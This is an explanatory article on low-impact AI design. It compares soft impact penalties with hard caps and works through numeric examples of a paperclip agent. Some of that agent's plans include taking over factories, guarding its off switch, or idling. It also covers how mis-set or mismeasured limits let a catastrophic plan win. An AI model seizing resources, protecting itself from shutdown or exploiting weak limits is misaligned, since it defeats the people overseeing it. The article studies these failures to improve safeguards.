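Turner defended the underlying idea to Shah with an example. An employer can tell a factory manager to make a lot of paperclips this month, but warn that he will be fired if he increases production capacity or upgrades the machines. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Shah replied that this sounds clear only because people already understand what an upgrade is. He asked whether the manager may repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours, or switch to a different source of steel that leads to fewer defects. He also asked what it would mean to work on curing cancer without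 becoming more able to cure it. Shah read the proposal as chasing immediate reward, which would limit a system "to the point of uselessness".

Krakovna objected that the penalty would fall on the wrong acts. She imagined an AI system whose task is to design new viruses in a laboratory. It would be penalized for reading biology textbooks, which would make it better at the task, but not for letting a virus escape and start a pandemic, which wouldn't. She also expected an agent of this kind either to do nothing or to pursue its reward as if there were no penalty, depending on λ. She wanted a test in a simulated world where an agent could put a strawberry on a plate, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. Turner would have to show that some agent chose the first option, rather than only switching between the other two as λ changed.

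### A job three moves away

A reader of Turner's essays raised a more basic problem. In the reader's example, an agent earns reward for making paperclips, but the most it can do on its next move is start moving its arm towards the wire. That move earns no reward, and the penalty discourages it because it makes the agent better able to earn reward later. The reader therefore expected the agent to stay still.

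Turner answered that an agent adds up reward over time, so it may take a step that lowers its reward now to get more later. Whether it does depends on the amounts, which can be calculated for a simple case, again as an illustration. A single reward of 1 is n moves ahead. At each step the agent can move forward or do nothing, and nothing else in the world changes. Reward that comes one step later is worth γ times as much, where γ, the discount, is slightly below 1.

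When n = 3 and γ = 0.9, the agent's ability at its task before the first move is 0.81 if it moves now and 0.729 if it waits one step, because waiting delays the reward. Under the plain form of the penalty, each move therefore counts as a gain in ability.

| Move | Q-value if it moves | Q-value if it waits | Gain | Gain as valued at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
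| Second | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.081 |
| Third | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.081 |

The gains add up to 0.243, so the whole job carries a penalty of 0.243λ for a reward that is worth 0.81 at the start. The agent goes ahead if λ is below 3.33. In general, each of the n moves costs λ × γ^(n−1) × (1 − γ) as valued at the start, and the reward is worth γ^(n−1), so the agent does the job only if

λ × n × (1 − γ) < 1

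Longer jobs need a smaller λ. With the same discount, the agent finishes a 100-move job only if λ is below 0.1. A more patient agent can finish under a larger λ, because it gains little power by moving now instead of waiting. With the discount of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used in their experiments, the limit on λ for a three-move job rises from 3.33 to about 83.

The condition loosens as the agent gets closer to finishing. The limit is 5 with two moves left and 10 with one left. An agent that finds the job worth starting will find it even more worthwhile after each move. In a predictable world, an agent under this penalty may therefore refuse to start a job, but it won't leave one half done.

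An unexpected change can make the agent stop halfway. With λ = 3, the agent starts the three-move job because the total penalty, 3 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.9, is less than the reward. Suppose that after the first move somebody unexpectedly blocks the way, and the reward is now five moves away. The penalty for the remaining moves is 3 × 5 × 0.1 = 1.5, which is more than the reward, so the agent stops where it is. The penalty for the first move doesn't affect this decision because the agent has already incurred it.

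An agent with more freedom might also change its plan even when nothing unexpected happens. Researchers call an agent time-inconsistent if it will later want to depart from the plan that looks best to it now. Armstrong argued that impact penalties have this flaw, and in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020) he considered two possible causes. One was the stepwise baseline, which starts afresh at every turn, and the other was the use of Q-values, which involve a search over everything the agent could do from then on. He concluded that the search causes the flaw. The flaw does not show on a straight path, where the agent has only one way to finish. Elsewhere, an agent may be able to affect its later penalties by restricting its own future actions, so the rule about refusing at the start may not hold.

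### What Turner's scaling changes

Turner's final formula produces the same pattern, but a much smaller λ is enough to keep the agent from starting. On the same three-move job, the first move raises the agent's ability from the next step onwards by 0.09. The formula divides this by 0.081, giving a penalty of 1.11λ, and the second move has the same penalty. The third move has none, because collecting the reward leaves nothing more to earn and the formula ignores losses. Discounted to the start, the two penalties total 2.11λ, so the agent does the job only if λ is below about 0.38, compared with 3.33 under the plain form.

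The limit still loosens as the agent makes progress. It rises to 0.81 after one move and disappears after two, so the agent again either refuses at the start or finishes the task.

Patience no longer helps much. Under the plain penalty, a patient agent gains so little power by moving now that the penalty nearly vanishes, but Turner's divisor shrinks along with the gain and cancels this effect. With a discount of 0.996, the limit is about 0.5 for three moves, compared with 83 under the plain penalty, and about 0.008 for 100 moves, compared with 2.5. Turner chose the divisor so that small gains in power would still be penalized, and as a result small steps towards the wire are penalized too.

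How the owner hands out the reward can matter more than λ. Suppose the agent earns a third of the reward for each of the three moves. Each move then reduces the reward left to earn, so the agent never expects more future reward after moving than after waiting, and Turner's formula gives no penalty at any λ. If the owner could reward every useful movement as it happened, the penalty would not stop the agent from working.

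Most jobs don't divide so conveniently. If making a paperclip takes two moves, reaching for the wire and then bending it, the agent earns nothing for reaching and is penalized by about λ each time. It works only if λ is smaller than the reward for a single paperclip. Designers could add a reward for reaching (a technique called reward shaping), but they would have to know in advance which movements are useful. The reader who raised the problem saw this as a limit on how clever the agent could be. If it thought of a new kind of paperclip machine that took many steps to build, its supervisors would not know to reward those steps, and it would do roughly what a person in its place would have done.

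Turner didn't think human imitation was the right comparison, but he accepted much of the criticism. He had meant the agent to carry out plans freely with the resources it already has, and to incur a serious penalty only for acquiring more. He compared the agent to a walker who starts 1,050 feet above sea level and may go anywhere between 1,000 and 1,400 feet. But the formula has no penalty-free range. It penalizes a step towards the wire as much as getting a new tool that saves one step, because both raise the agent's ability by the same amount.

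On AXRP, Turner said it might still be possible to find a sensible measure that would penalise an agent for "super increasing" its ability at its main goal without penalising it for making widgets. In his reply to the reader, he called it weird that his final formula penalises an agent for moving towards its objective. He had come to think that an agent has more sensible incentives when it is penalised for gains in its average ability across many goals than for gains in its ability at its own goal.

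## How does a soft penalty differ from a hard cap?

The penalties described so far are soft, so an agent will accept any amount of impact if the reward is large enough. The alternative is a hard cap, a maximum impact that no amount of reward can justify exceeding. Amodei and colleagues' impact budget was an early suggestion of this kind. A penalised agent chooses the plan p with the highest expected reward R(p) after subtracting the penalty λ · I(p). A capped agent chooses the plan with the largest

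R(p), among plans with I(p) ≤ L

where L is the limit. If two plans within the limit earn the same reward, the capped agent takes the one with less impact. Many AI systems already work under crude caps, since denying an agent a tool also limits what it can do.

### Six plans for the workshop

Suppose the paperclip agent has six plans, again with invented figures. It can do nothing, make a small batch, make a medium batch, set up an efficient production line, fill the full order, or take over every factory it can reach.

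| Plan | Reward | Impact | Penalised agent picks it if λ is | Capped agent picks it if L is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | above 0.5 | below 1 |
| Small batch | 0.5 | 1 | 0.15 to 0.5 | 1 to 2 |
| Medium batch | 0.6 | 2 | never | 2 to 3 |
| Efficient line | 0.8 | 3 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 3 to 5 |
| Full order | 0.9 | 5 | 0.003 to 0.05 | 5 to 40 |
| Takeover | 1.0 | 40 | below 0.003 | 40 or more |

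The penalised agent switches to a higher-impact plan when the extra reward per unit of extra impact exceeds λ. The small batch earns 0.5 for one unit of impact, so the agent starts work when λ drops below 0.5. The efficient line adds 0.3 for two more units, or 0.15 per unit. The full order adds 0.1 for another two, or 0.05 per unit, and the takeover adds 0.1 for another 35, or about 0.003 per unit.

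The medium batch adds 0.1 to the small batch's reward for one more unit, so the agent prefers it to the small batch only when λ is below 0.1. At those values the agent prefers the efficient line to both, so no value of λ makes it choose the medium batch. An agent with a cap of 2 does choose it, because the efficient line is over the cap.

Turner proved a general lemma that if a penalised agent would pick a plan at some λ, a capped agent would pick the same plan at some limit. One such limit is the plan's own impact. If any plan within that limit offered more reward, the penalised agent would have chosen it instead, since it would have no more impact. The medium batch shows that the reverse is false.

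All six plans are on the trade-off frontier, because switching from one to another never improves reward or impact without worsening the other. A cap can select any plan on the frontier, but a penalty misses plans that lie in a dent. The medium batch is in a dent because, on a graph of reward against impact, it falls below the straight line joining the small-batch and efficient-line plans. At an impact of 2, the medium batch has a reward of 0.6, while the line is at 0.65.

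### Which agent leaves work half done?

A cap can leave work half done where a penalty would not, for example when reward and impact both grow in proportion to the work. Suppose each of 100 paperclips adds 0.01 to the impact and the limit is 0.6. The capped agent makes 60 and stops. If the owner rewards only a full box of 100, the capped agent makes none, whereas a penalised agent would fill the box at any λ below 1.

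A capped agent takes more precautions against failure than a penalised one. Impact within the limit isn't penalised, so the agent takes every useful precaution that fits. In the example with spare machines, each with an impact of 0.1, a penalised agent at λ = 1 stopped at one spare and a 96% success rate. An agent with a cap of 0.3 on spares buys three and succeeds 99.84% of the time, although the third adds less than a percentage point. It would also guard its off switch if that fitted within the limit and made success even slightly more likely.

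A capped agent may use its whole allowance for a tiny gain. With a limit of 40, it chooses the takeover to earn an extra 0.1, and would do the same for 0.001. A limit that is slightly too low can also leave it idle. If the efficient line were the only way to make paperclips, an agent with a cap of 2.9 would do nothing, while a penalised agent at λ = 0.1 would score 0.5 and go ahead.

### When the impact measure is wrong

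A penalised agent at λ = 0.1 and an agent with a cap of 3 both choose the efficient line. If the designers' measure overstates that plan's impact as 3.1 instead of 3, the penalised agent keeps the same plan and its score drops from 0.5 to 0.49. The capped agent has to switch to the medium batch and loses a quarter of its reward.

The cap does better when there is a large error in the other direction. If the measure misses nine-tenths of the takeover's impact and gives it as 4, the takeover scores 0.6 under the penalty, while the efficient line still scores 0.5, so the penalised agent takes over. The capped agent does not, because 4 is above its limit. The cap would fail only if the error brought the measured impact down to 3 or less, and it would then do nothing to discourage the takeover.

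Some measurement errors affect every plan alike. If the measure gives half the true impact of every plan, the effect is the same as halving the penalty weight λ or doubling the cap L, so both methods become looser.

### The bucket and the fire

Krakovna argued for penalties in reply to an example from Armstrong, in which an agent is heading for the far end of a swimming pool and can kick a bucket of water out of its way. The spill is irreversible, so the agent should normally leave the bucket alone, but it should kick the bucket if there is a fire at the far end. Krakovna proposed putting a low weight on the penalty when the task is to put out a fire. She said this was why impact measures trade reward against a penalty instead of forbidding irreversible actions. If the contents of the bucket are valuable in themselves, designers can give extra weight to the states or auxiliary goals that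 depend on them.

Designers could raise a cap for the firefighting task too, so her argument is strongest against a fixed ban. A penalty has a clearer advantage when the same agent faces both situations. Suppose kicking the bucket has an impact of 1 and λ is 0.5, so the penalty is 0.5. If the kick only saves the agent a few seconds, worth 0.1, it walks round. If the kick lets it put out a fire, worth 10, it kicks the bucket, without anyone changing a setting. A cap would allow the kick in both cases or in neither. But this depends on a reward that reflects how much the fire matters, and designers want power limits partly because they expect the reward to be wrong.

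This flexibility is a weakness when no reward could justify the harm. A reader asked Turner to imagine a plan with an impact of 10^50 and a reward of 10^1000. Such a plan would probably involve taking over the universe, and an ordinary λ would not stop it, so the reader preferred a cap. Turner replied that reward in his setting is always between 0 and 1. With that bound, a plan with an impact above 1/λ always scores less than doing nothing.

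### When a penalty can replace a ban

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, calculated how large a penalty must be to work as a ban. In the preprint's small simulated world, people ask an agent for water. The agent earns 3 for serving someone and r for ignoring the request and doing its own task. If the designers subtract a fixed penalty c for the harm of ignoring the request, the agent still ignores it whenever r is greater than 3 + c. Even a penalty of 1,000 fails once r exceeds 1,003, and no finite penalty is enough if r can grow without limit.

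A finite penalty can be enough if the agent's values have a known range. Suppose that, before any penalty, every action is worth between −M and M to the agent. In the worst case, every permitted action is worth −M and a forbidden action is worth M. The penalty must make the forbidden action worth less:

M − c < −M, so c > 2M

At exactly 2M, the two can tie. Above 2M, the agent chooses as it would under an outright ban, provided it breaks ties the same way.

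In the workshop, rewards run from 0 to 1, so the rewards of two plans can differ by at most 1. An extra penalty of more than 1 on every plan over the limit would therefore work as a cap. The penalty has to exceed the range of the total reward an action could lead to. If the agent can earn up to 1 at every step, its total can reach 20 with Balogh's discount of 0.95, so the penalty has to be more than 20.

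An ordinary soft penalty can also rule out the takeover. At λ = 0.03, the takeover's penalty is 1.2, which is more than any plan can earn, and the agent chooses the full order. This works because the takeover has eight times the impact of the most disruptive useful plan. If their impacts were similar, a λ large enough to rule out the takeover would also rule out the useful plan.

Balogh's fixed penalty applies only to forbidden actions, so someone must first decide which actions to forbid. Shah's flat penalty applied to every action and left the agent idle.

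Balogh's own design uses a ban, which the preprint calls a veto. If every available action breaks the limit, the agent must take one of the least harmful, so it always has a permitted action. The veto also takes later steps into account. Suppose someone needs water within two steps and the water is poisoned. If the agent spends the first step on its own task, nobody is harmed immediately, but on the second step it can only give poisoned water or miss the deadline. The veto therefore requires the agent to replace the water on the first step.

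A cap that checked only immediate harm would have allowed the first step. When Balogh removed the look-ahead in tests, the agents failed people they could have helped. With the look-ahead, they caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. They also completed their task in all 270 episodes of a second test, in which an agent prepares a reply and then speaks it. Both test worlds were small enough for Balogh to list every situation, which nobody could do for a real workplace.

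### Limits on average impact

Researchers usually describe an agent that acts step by step as a Markov decision process. The description lists the situations the agent can face, its actions, the chances of what happens next and the rewards. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost to each step and limits the expected total. Altman wrote a book on the subject in 1999, which *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), a paper on agents with ranked objectives, cites. If the cost is impact, the problem is to

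maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ L

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the impact at step t, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over all random outcomes. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the agent looks for the best one.

Because the limit applies to an average, the agent can earn more reward on average by choosing at random. Suppose it tosses a coin before each order, making the small batch on heads and setting up the efficient line on tails. Its average impact is 2 and its average reward is 0.65, which is more than the 0.6 from the medium batch. An agent with a limit of 2 on average impact therefore ignores the medium batch, just as a penalised agent does.

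Random choice fills in the dents in the frontier with straight lines, and a penalty can reach any point on the result. To see the connection, take a policy π with average reward R(π) and average impact C(π), and subtract λ for each unit of impact over the limit:

R(π) − λ(C(π) − L) = R(π) − λC(π) + λL

The last term is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximises this score also maximises the ordinary penalised score. For each limit there is a λ at which the best policy under the limit is also a best policy under the penalty. Learning programs can search for this λ by raising it when average impact is above the limit and lowering it when average impact is below.

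In the workshop, a limit of 2 on average impact corresponds to λ = 0.15. At that value, the small batch and the efficient line both score 0.35, so the agent needs the limit as well as the penalty to determine how often to choose each.

This equivalence is a problem if the limit is meant to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose the designers set the average limit at 6, expecting the agent to fill the full order with an impact of 5. The agent can do better by filling the order 34 times out of 35 and taking over the factories on the 35th. Its average impact is then 6, and its average reward rises from 0.9 to about 0.903. An agent with a cap of 6 on every run would never take over the factories.

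Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, distinguish two ways of scoring an agent with several objectives. The first applies the designers' trade-off to the average results, which suits a policy run many times when only the overall balance matters. The second applies the trade-off to each run and then averages the scores. A cap meant to prevent even one takeover needs the second method.

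A limit on each run also requires the agent to keep count. If it has used 3 units of a budget of 5, it must remember this when it chooses its next action. Vamplew and Foale's title indicates that an agent that relies on such a count must still receive its reward signals after training. In the workshop, the designers therefore cannot remove the impact measure once the agent starts work.

### Putting safety first, up to a threshold

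Some methods rank the agent's objectives instead of adding them together. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) train agents to do as well as possible on a first objective and to use a second only to choose among policies that do equally well on the first. They prove that their algorithms find such policies and compare the algorithms with other methods for learning under safety constraints. A strict ranking with low impact first would make the workshop agent useless, because only doing nothing has zero impact.

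Unlike a soft penalty, a threshold gives the agent no credit for reducing its expected impact below a set level. The agent first tries to stay below that level, then maximises its task reward. If no action meets the threshold, it chooses the one that comes closest. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues tested several rules of this type against an ordinary learning agent in small simulated worlds in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021). They gave each agent an incomplete reward and scored its behaviour with a fuller measure that was not available to the agent.

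They measured impact as change from the starting state and returned the penalty when the agent undid a change. An agent that opens a door can recover the penalty by closing it, which Krakovna's agent on its way to the shop could not do. But their method brings back the starting-state baseline, which gave agents a reason to take the sushi off the belt.

Vamplew and colleagues also found that thresholds can make an agent's choices unstable when its estimates are noisy. If the threshold is 3 and the agent's estimate for the efficient line moves between 2.9 and 3.1 as it learns, its choice of plan can change each time the estimate crosses the threshold. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) return to the problem in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, where they list sensitivity to overestimated values as a weakness of agents with several objectives.

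Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that earlier ranking methods had no guarantees, because the standard equation for learning values step by step does not apply to them. Some of these agents never reached their goal. Tercan and Prabhu propose fixes for many of these cases and a new algorithm that adjusts the whole policy.

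### Penalties that get steeper

Designers can also keep a soft penalty but make each further unit of impact cost more than the last. Squaring the impact is a simple way to do this:

R(p) − μ · I(p)²

where μ is the new penalty weight. In the workshop, the full order becomes the best plan when μ falls below 0.00625, and the takeover only when μ falls below about 0.000063. The range of weights that produces the full order spans a factor of about 98, compared with 17.5 under the ordinary penalty. Squaring still skips the medium batch, but cubing does not. With impact cubed, the medium batch is the best plan for weights between about 0.0105 and 0.0143. As a penalty gets steeper it behaves more like a cap, but a large enough reward can still outweigh it.

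Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, compared a squared penalty and three other curves with the threshold rule that had done best in Vamplew and colleagues' tests. Their most successful curve counts harm exponentially and reward only logarithmically, so a task reward of r adds ln(1 + r) to the agent's score and a harm of h subtracts eʰ − 1. The agent needs a reward of about 4.6 to outweigh one unit of harm, about 594 to outweigh two, and more than 190 million to outweigh three. The formula sets no hard limit on harm, but in practice few rewards would be large enough to outweigh three units.

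They trained each agent for 5,000 episodes in four small worlds. They also repeated the tests with the task reward or the harm signal multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 100. One world was a version of the box puzzle in which a push into the corner is permanent. These are average scores there during training, when the agents were still making mistakes:

| Change to the signals | Threshold | Exponential harm, logarithmic reward | Squared harm |
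|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.91 | 11.06 | −15.35 |
| Task reward × 100 | 9.90 | 10.86 | −15.17 |
| Harm × 0.1 | −15.24 | −14.36 | −15.17 |
| Harm × 100 | 10.67 | 2.97 | 11.14 |

The threshold and exponential agents both performed well when the task reward was 100 times too large, but both failed when the harm signal was a tenth of its proper size. A harm signal 100 times too large barely affected the threshold agent but greatly reduced the exponential agent's score. Understating harm is therefore the more serious error for designers.

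The squared penalty's poor result may be only weak evidence against squaring. The researchers later explained that the penalty needs a signal for the total harm present, but the signal in these worlds gave each change in harm instead. Squaring a change removes its sign, so the agent is penalized as much for repairing damage as for causing it.

The threshold agent learned slowly in a world where it had to carry bottles that might fall and break. It averaged 2.55 during training, compared with 5.57 for the exponential curve. In the group's later tests, the agent sometimes stopped making progress because its own random practice moves made every way of finishing look too risky. It recovered as those moves became rarer. In the 2021 tests, the threshold and the best of the new curves performed almost the same by the end of training.

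Smith and colleagues expected an agent to be more likely to stay idle as designers give it more objectives. If the agent judges each action by the objective that action serves worst, and it has dozens of objectives, almost any action will harm at least one, so the agent will usually do nothing. They suggest that the agent should ask a person for help when this rule blocks the action with the highest total score across all objectives and no other usable plan remains.

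### Limiting the loss of performance

Designers who worry most that an agent will be useless can limit how much task performance it gives up, instead of limiting its impact. In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) have the agent work out how well it could do its task if it ignored side effects. The designers then allow it to fall short of that by a set amount, called the slack, and the agent causes as little harm as it can within that limit.

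The best reward in the workshop is 1. With a slack of 0.1, the agent considers only plans that earn at least 0.9 and chooses the full order. At 0.2 it chooses the efficient line, and at 0.4 it chooses the medium batch, which it would not choose under any ordinary penalty. If the slack is less than 1, the agent never stays idle.

In Saisubramanian and colleagues' approach, the agent learns a penalty for side effects while it works, from human feedback or its own exploration, so designers don't need to know the side effects in advance. *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (2020), a shorter paper on the same approach, reports that the method reduced side effects in three test domains. It also reports that different kinds of feedback introduce different biases, which affect the side effects the agent learns to recognise.

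*Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to groups of agents whose combined actions cause harm. In two domains, agents that coordinated avoided side effects better than agents that did not, while staying within the slack allowed on their assigned tasks.

The slack guarantees a level of performance but doesn't limit harm. With a slack of 0.05, the agent takes over because no other workshop plan qualifies. The method suits a robot whose worst side effect is a dirty rug. For an agent that could seize the factories, designers would still need to cap impact and accept that some orders might go unfilled.

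## How strong should the limit be?

Designers must choose a number for both soft penalties and hard caps. If the limit is too strict, the agent does nothing, and if it is too loose, the agent may do what the designers wanted to prevent. Designers usually start with a limit so strict that the agent stays idle, then relax it until the work is good enough. For a soft penalty, relaxing the limit means lowering λ.

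The procedure works with the six workshop plans in the previous section, because the agent fills the whole order long before λ is low enough for the takeover. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) consider the procedure safe in principle. But it depends on the agent passing smoothly from safe and ineffective to harmful and effective, with a safe and effective range in between. They regard the choice of penalty weight as an open problem even for designers who can measure impact correctly.

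### How relaxing the limit can go wrong

Designers who lower λ in steps that are too large can miss the safe range. Suppose the workshop agent makes small batches at λ = 0.2 and the owner wants more. If the designers cut λ by a factor of 100, to 0.002, they pass the values at which the agent would use the efficient line or make the full order, and it takes over the factories.

Lowering λ in smaller steps doesn't help if λ has no safe range. Suppose the efficient line is the only useful plan, and the designers' measure puts its impact at 35 instead of 3, close to the takeover's 40. The takeover earns 1, so it beats doing nothing once λ drops below 0.025. The efficient line earns 0.8, so it beats doing nothing only once λ drops below about 0.023. The agent therefore switches directly from doing nothing to the takeover, however small the steps are.

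Lindner and colleagues expect this problem in environments where small actions have large and unpredictable effects. Moving around may change next month's weather, so the measure counts ordinary movement as high-impact. The agent then stays idle unless λ is very small, and at that λ the penalty may be too weak to prevent real harm. The problem gets worse as agents learn to predict the consequences of their actions in more detail, because they then count more changes. Describing the world in broader terms, such as total sales instead of each customer's purchases, removes some irrelevant changes. But it doesn't make the weather less sensitive, and an advanced agent might replace the designers' description with a finer one of its own. Lindner and colleagues are less worried about environments that are sensitive only to unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, because an agent can do most jobs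 without them.

Designers may also fail to notice that they have left the safe range. Some harm takes years to appear, and Naiff and Goel point out that the agent may foresee it when its designers don't. Designers testing each new setting would then see good work and no damage, and would keep the setting or relax it further.

The initial limit can be dangerous too. *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (TurnTrout, 2020) describes a team about to launch a capable AI system. They have proved that once the agent becomes useful, they can double the limit without making a catastrophe its best plan, and they intend to start at 1 and increase it modestly. But the proof concerns ratios between limits, so it doesn't establish that 1 is safe. Depending on the units, an impact of 1 could mean bending a wire or flattening a city.

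He suggests choosing a unit with a known meaning, such as the impact of making one paperclip. The designers start with λ equal to 1 divided by that impact. Since rewards never exceed 1, the agent would then rather do nothing than carry out any plan with more impact than making one paperclip. They then use the impact of two paperclips, then three, and so on. In the workshop, if the small batch is 50 paperclips with a total impact of 1, the agent would start work at the 100th setting, fill the full order at about the 1,000th, and prefer the takeover only at about the 17,500th.

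### A buffer before catastrophe

The workshop designers can count these settings only because they have a complete list of plans. Turner wanted a guarantee that didn't require one. His criterion uses four numbers:

- I_cat, the lowest impact of any catastrophic plan
- I_ok, the highest impact of any satisfactory plan on the trade-off frontier
- r_best, the reward of the best satisfactory plan
- r_min, the lowest reward that the designers would accept

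Rewards run from 0 to 1, so a catastrophic plan scores below doing nothing as long as λ is above 1/I_cat.

The best satisfactory plan scores at least r_best − λ × I_ok. A plan that earns less than r_min must score less than r_min, because the penalty can only lower its score. The agent therefore rejects every inadequate plan once λ is below (r_best − r_min)/I_ok. Dividing this value of λ by the one at which a catastrophe first becomes possible gives the criterion:

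(I_cat ÷ I_ok) × (r_best − r_min) ≥ 1 + b

Here b is the size of the buffer. If the inequality holds, no catastrophe can become the agent's best plan until the designers relax the limit to 1 + b times the level that guarantees a satisfactory plan.

In TurnTrout's example, every catastrophe has at least 10 times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ in reward by at least 0.3. Multiplying 10 by 0.3 gives 3, so b is 2 and the designers can relax the limit threefold. If reasonable plans have an impact of at most 1, the agent does acceptable work at any λ between 0.1 and 0.3. Designers who trust the four numbers can choose a value in that range and get a reasonable plan on the first try.

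The guarantee requires that the number of possible plans is finite, that at least one is satisfactory, and that the agent finds the plan with the highest penalised score. If rewards don't run from 0 to 1, the designers divide the reward gap by the full range of rewards. For an agent that acts step by step, reward and impact both mean discounted totals over the whole run. Many small penalties can therefore add up over a long, harmless job and bring its total impact closer to that of a short catastrophe.

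The formula includes the reward gap because an agent often has many plans that are almost equally good. Turner first worked out when a single chosen plan must become the agent's best, but the result was useless in practice. A plan has to earn more reward than the plan ranked just below it, and if a computer stores rewards to about seven decimal places, the two may differ by one ten-millionth. The limit might then have to rise to ten million times the plan's impact before the agent was sure to choose it. Designers rarely care which of two nearly identical plans they get, so the criterion covers a range of acceptable plans.

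If the owner has high standards, that range is narrower and the set of available plans must be safer. For a threefold margin, catastrophes must have 10 times the impact of useful plans if the reward gap is 0.3, 30 times if it is 0.1, and 300 times if it is 0.01.

This version is more cautious than it needs to be, because it compares a catastrophe with doing nothing. By the time the designers have relaxed the limit that far, the agent also has a satisfactory plan available. Turner's refined criterion makes the comparison with that plan:

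((I_cat − I_ok) ÷ I_ok) × ((r_best − r_min) ÷ (1 − r_min)) ≥ 1 + b

If the worst reasonable plan in his example earns 0.4, the left side is 9 × 0.3/0.6, or 4.5. The designers can then relax the limit by a factor of 4.5, which makes b equal to 3.5. (The post gives the buffer itself as 4.5, which doesn't match its own definition.)

Even the refined criterion can understate the margin. Suppose the workshop owner will accept only the efficient line or the full order. The simple criterion gives 8 × 0.1 = 0.8, which guarantees nothing. The refined one gives 3.5, but the agent chooses one of those two plans over a 52-fold range of λ. A penalty that fails the criterion therefore isn't necessarily unsafe.

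For a hard cap, the condition is that catastrophes have at least 1 + b times the impact of reasonable plans. If they have 10 times the impact, designers could relax a cap tenfold, compared with a guaranteed threefold for a penalty. Turner still preferred penalties, partly because they tend to leave a wider range before catastrophe in practice. Under a cap, the workshop agent starts filling the full order at 5 and takes over at 40, which is an eightfold range. Under the penalty, the range is 17.5-fold.

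### Judging the impact ratio

The criterion replaces a guess about λ with a guess about the ratio between the impacts of catastrophes and useful plans. Designers can estimate the impact of useful plans by imagining some or trying them out. To find the lowest impact of any catastrophe, they would have to consider every catastrophic plan that a capable agent might think of, including those that no person has thought of. TurnTrout accepts that reasoning about the ratio will remain informal, but he considers it an improvement because it is "informal reasoning about the right thing" rather than a feeling that the penalty is probably severe enough.

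Designers who are unsure of the impacts can assume a high one for useful plans and a low one for catastrophes. The guarantee still holds if they err in those directions, but the range of λ gets narrower and may disappear. Naiff and Goel expect people to disagree less about how much an act changes the world than about whether the change is good, which gives some reason to think that people could agree on such estimates. When people differ, they suggest using the highest estimate, which is cautious for judging what an agent may do. But if this inflates the estimates for catastrophes as well as for useful plans, the ratio may look safer than it is.

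The ratio is also a quick way to test a proposed measure. Shah's flat penalty gives every active plan the same impact, so its ratio is 1. Since the reward gap can't exceed 1, no buffer is possible.

Even with a good estimate, people could still relax the limit too far. On AXRP, Turner imagined that designers had a correct "impact knob" but didn't know how to turn it up far enough for the work they wanted. Competing firms would feel pressure to turn it a little further. Each would decide alone, so one incautious firm could cause a disaster even if the others were careful. He expected someone to turn the knob too far, which was one reason he had become less hopeful about using impact limits on very capable systems.

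### Adjusting λ after each harm

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (May 2026), Overman and Bayati proposed letting a program adjust the penalty weight, λ, while the agent works. Designers choose an acceptable rate of harm instead of choosing λ themselves.

The agent first gives each available action a score, U, for how useful it expects the action to be. Several overseers, which can be smaller AI models, then score the same actions. One action is the baseline, a safe choice such as doing nothing or handing the decision to a person. The penalty for action a in situation s, written Δ(s, a), is the total difference between the overseers' scores for that action and their scores for the baseline. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

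U(s, a) − λ × Δ(s, a)

AUP's penalty has the same form as Overman and Bayati's, but it uses Q-values for auxiliary goals instead of the overseers' scores. Overman and Bayati allow any kind of score, so their penalty measures power only if the scores do.

After each action, the program observes how much harm it caused, from 0 to 1, and updates λ:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here ℓₜ is the harm at step t, α is the target rate, and η (eta) sets the size of the adjustment. If η is 0.1 and α is 5%, a fully harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. λ therefore stays steady on average when one action in 20 is fully harmful and the rest are harmless. After a long run of harmless actions, the rule as written could push λ below zero, which would reward the agent for departing from the baseline. Overman and Bayati also use a version that keeps λ from going below zero.

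They prove a limit on the average harm over the first n steps:

average harm ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) ÷ n

λ₀ is the starting weight, and λ̄ is a weight above which the agent always takes the baseline action. If λ̄ is 0.9, λ₀ is 0 and the other numbers are as before, the second term is 10/n. The limit on average harm is then 15% after 100 steps, 6% after 1,000 and 5.1% after 10,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary has arranged, as long as the baseline action is always harmless.

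### The weight at which the agent becomes idle

The proof depends on λ̄ being finite. For each situation, Overman and Bayati calculate

λ*(s) = the largest value of (U(s, a) − U(s, a₀)) ÷ Δ(s, a)

where a₀ is the baseline and a ranges over the other available actions. If none of them is more useful than the baseline, λ* is zero. At or above λ*, the penalty on every action at least cancels its advantage over the baseline, and the agent breaks ties in favour of the baseline. λ̄ is the largest λ* in any situation. It is finite if there are finitely many situations and actions and the overseers' scores always distinguish other actions from the baseline.

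Suppose the workshop agent rates the usefulness of idleness at 3, running a batch at 6 and taking the master key at 8. The overseers' scores differ from their scores for idleness by a total of 2 for the batch and 10 for the key. Running the batch stops being better than idleness at λ = 3/2 = 1.5, and taking the key does at λ = 5/10 = 0.5, so λ* is 1.5. The agent takes the key when λ is below 0.25, runs the batch when λ is between 0.25 and 1.5, and does nothing from 1.5 upwards.

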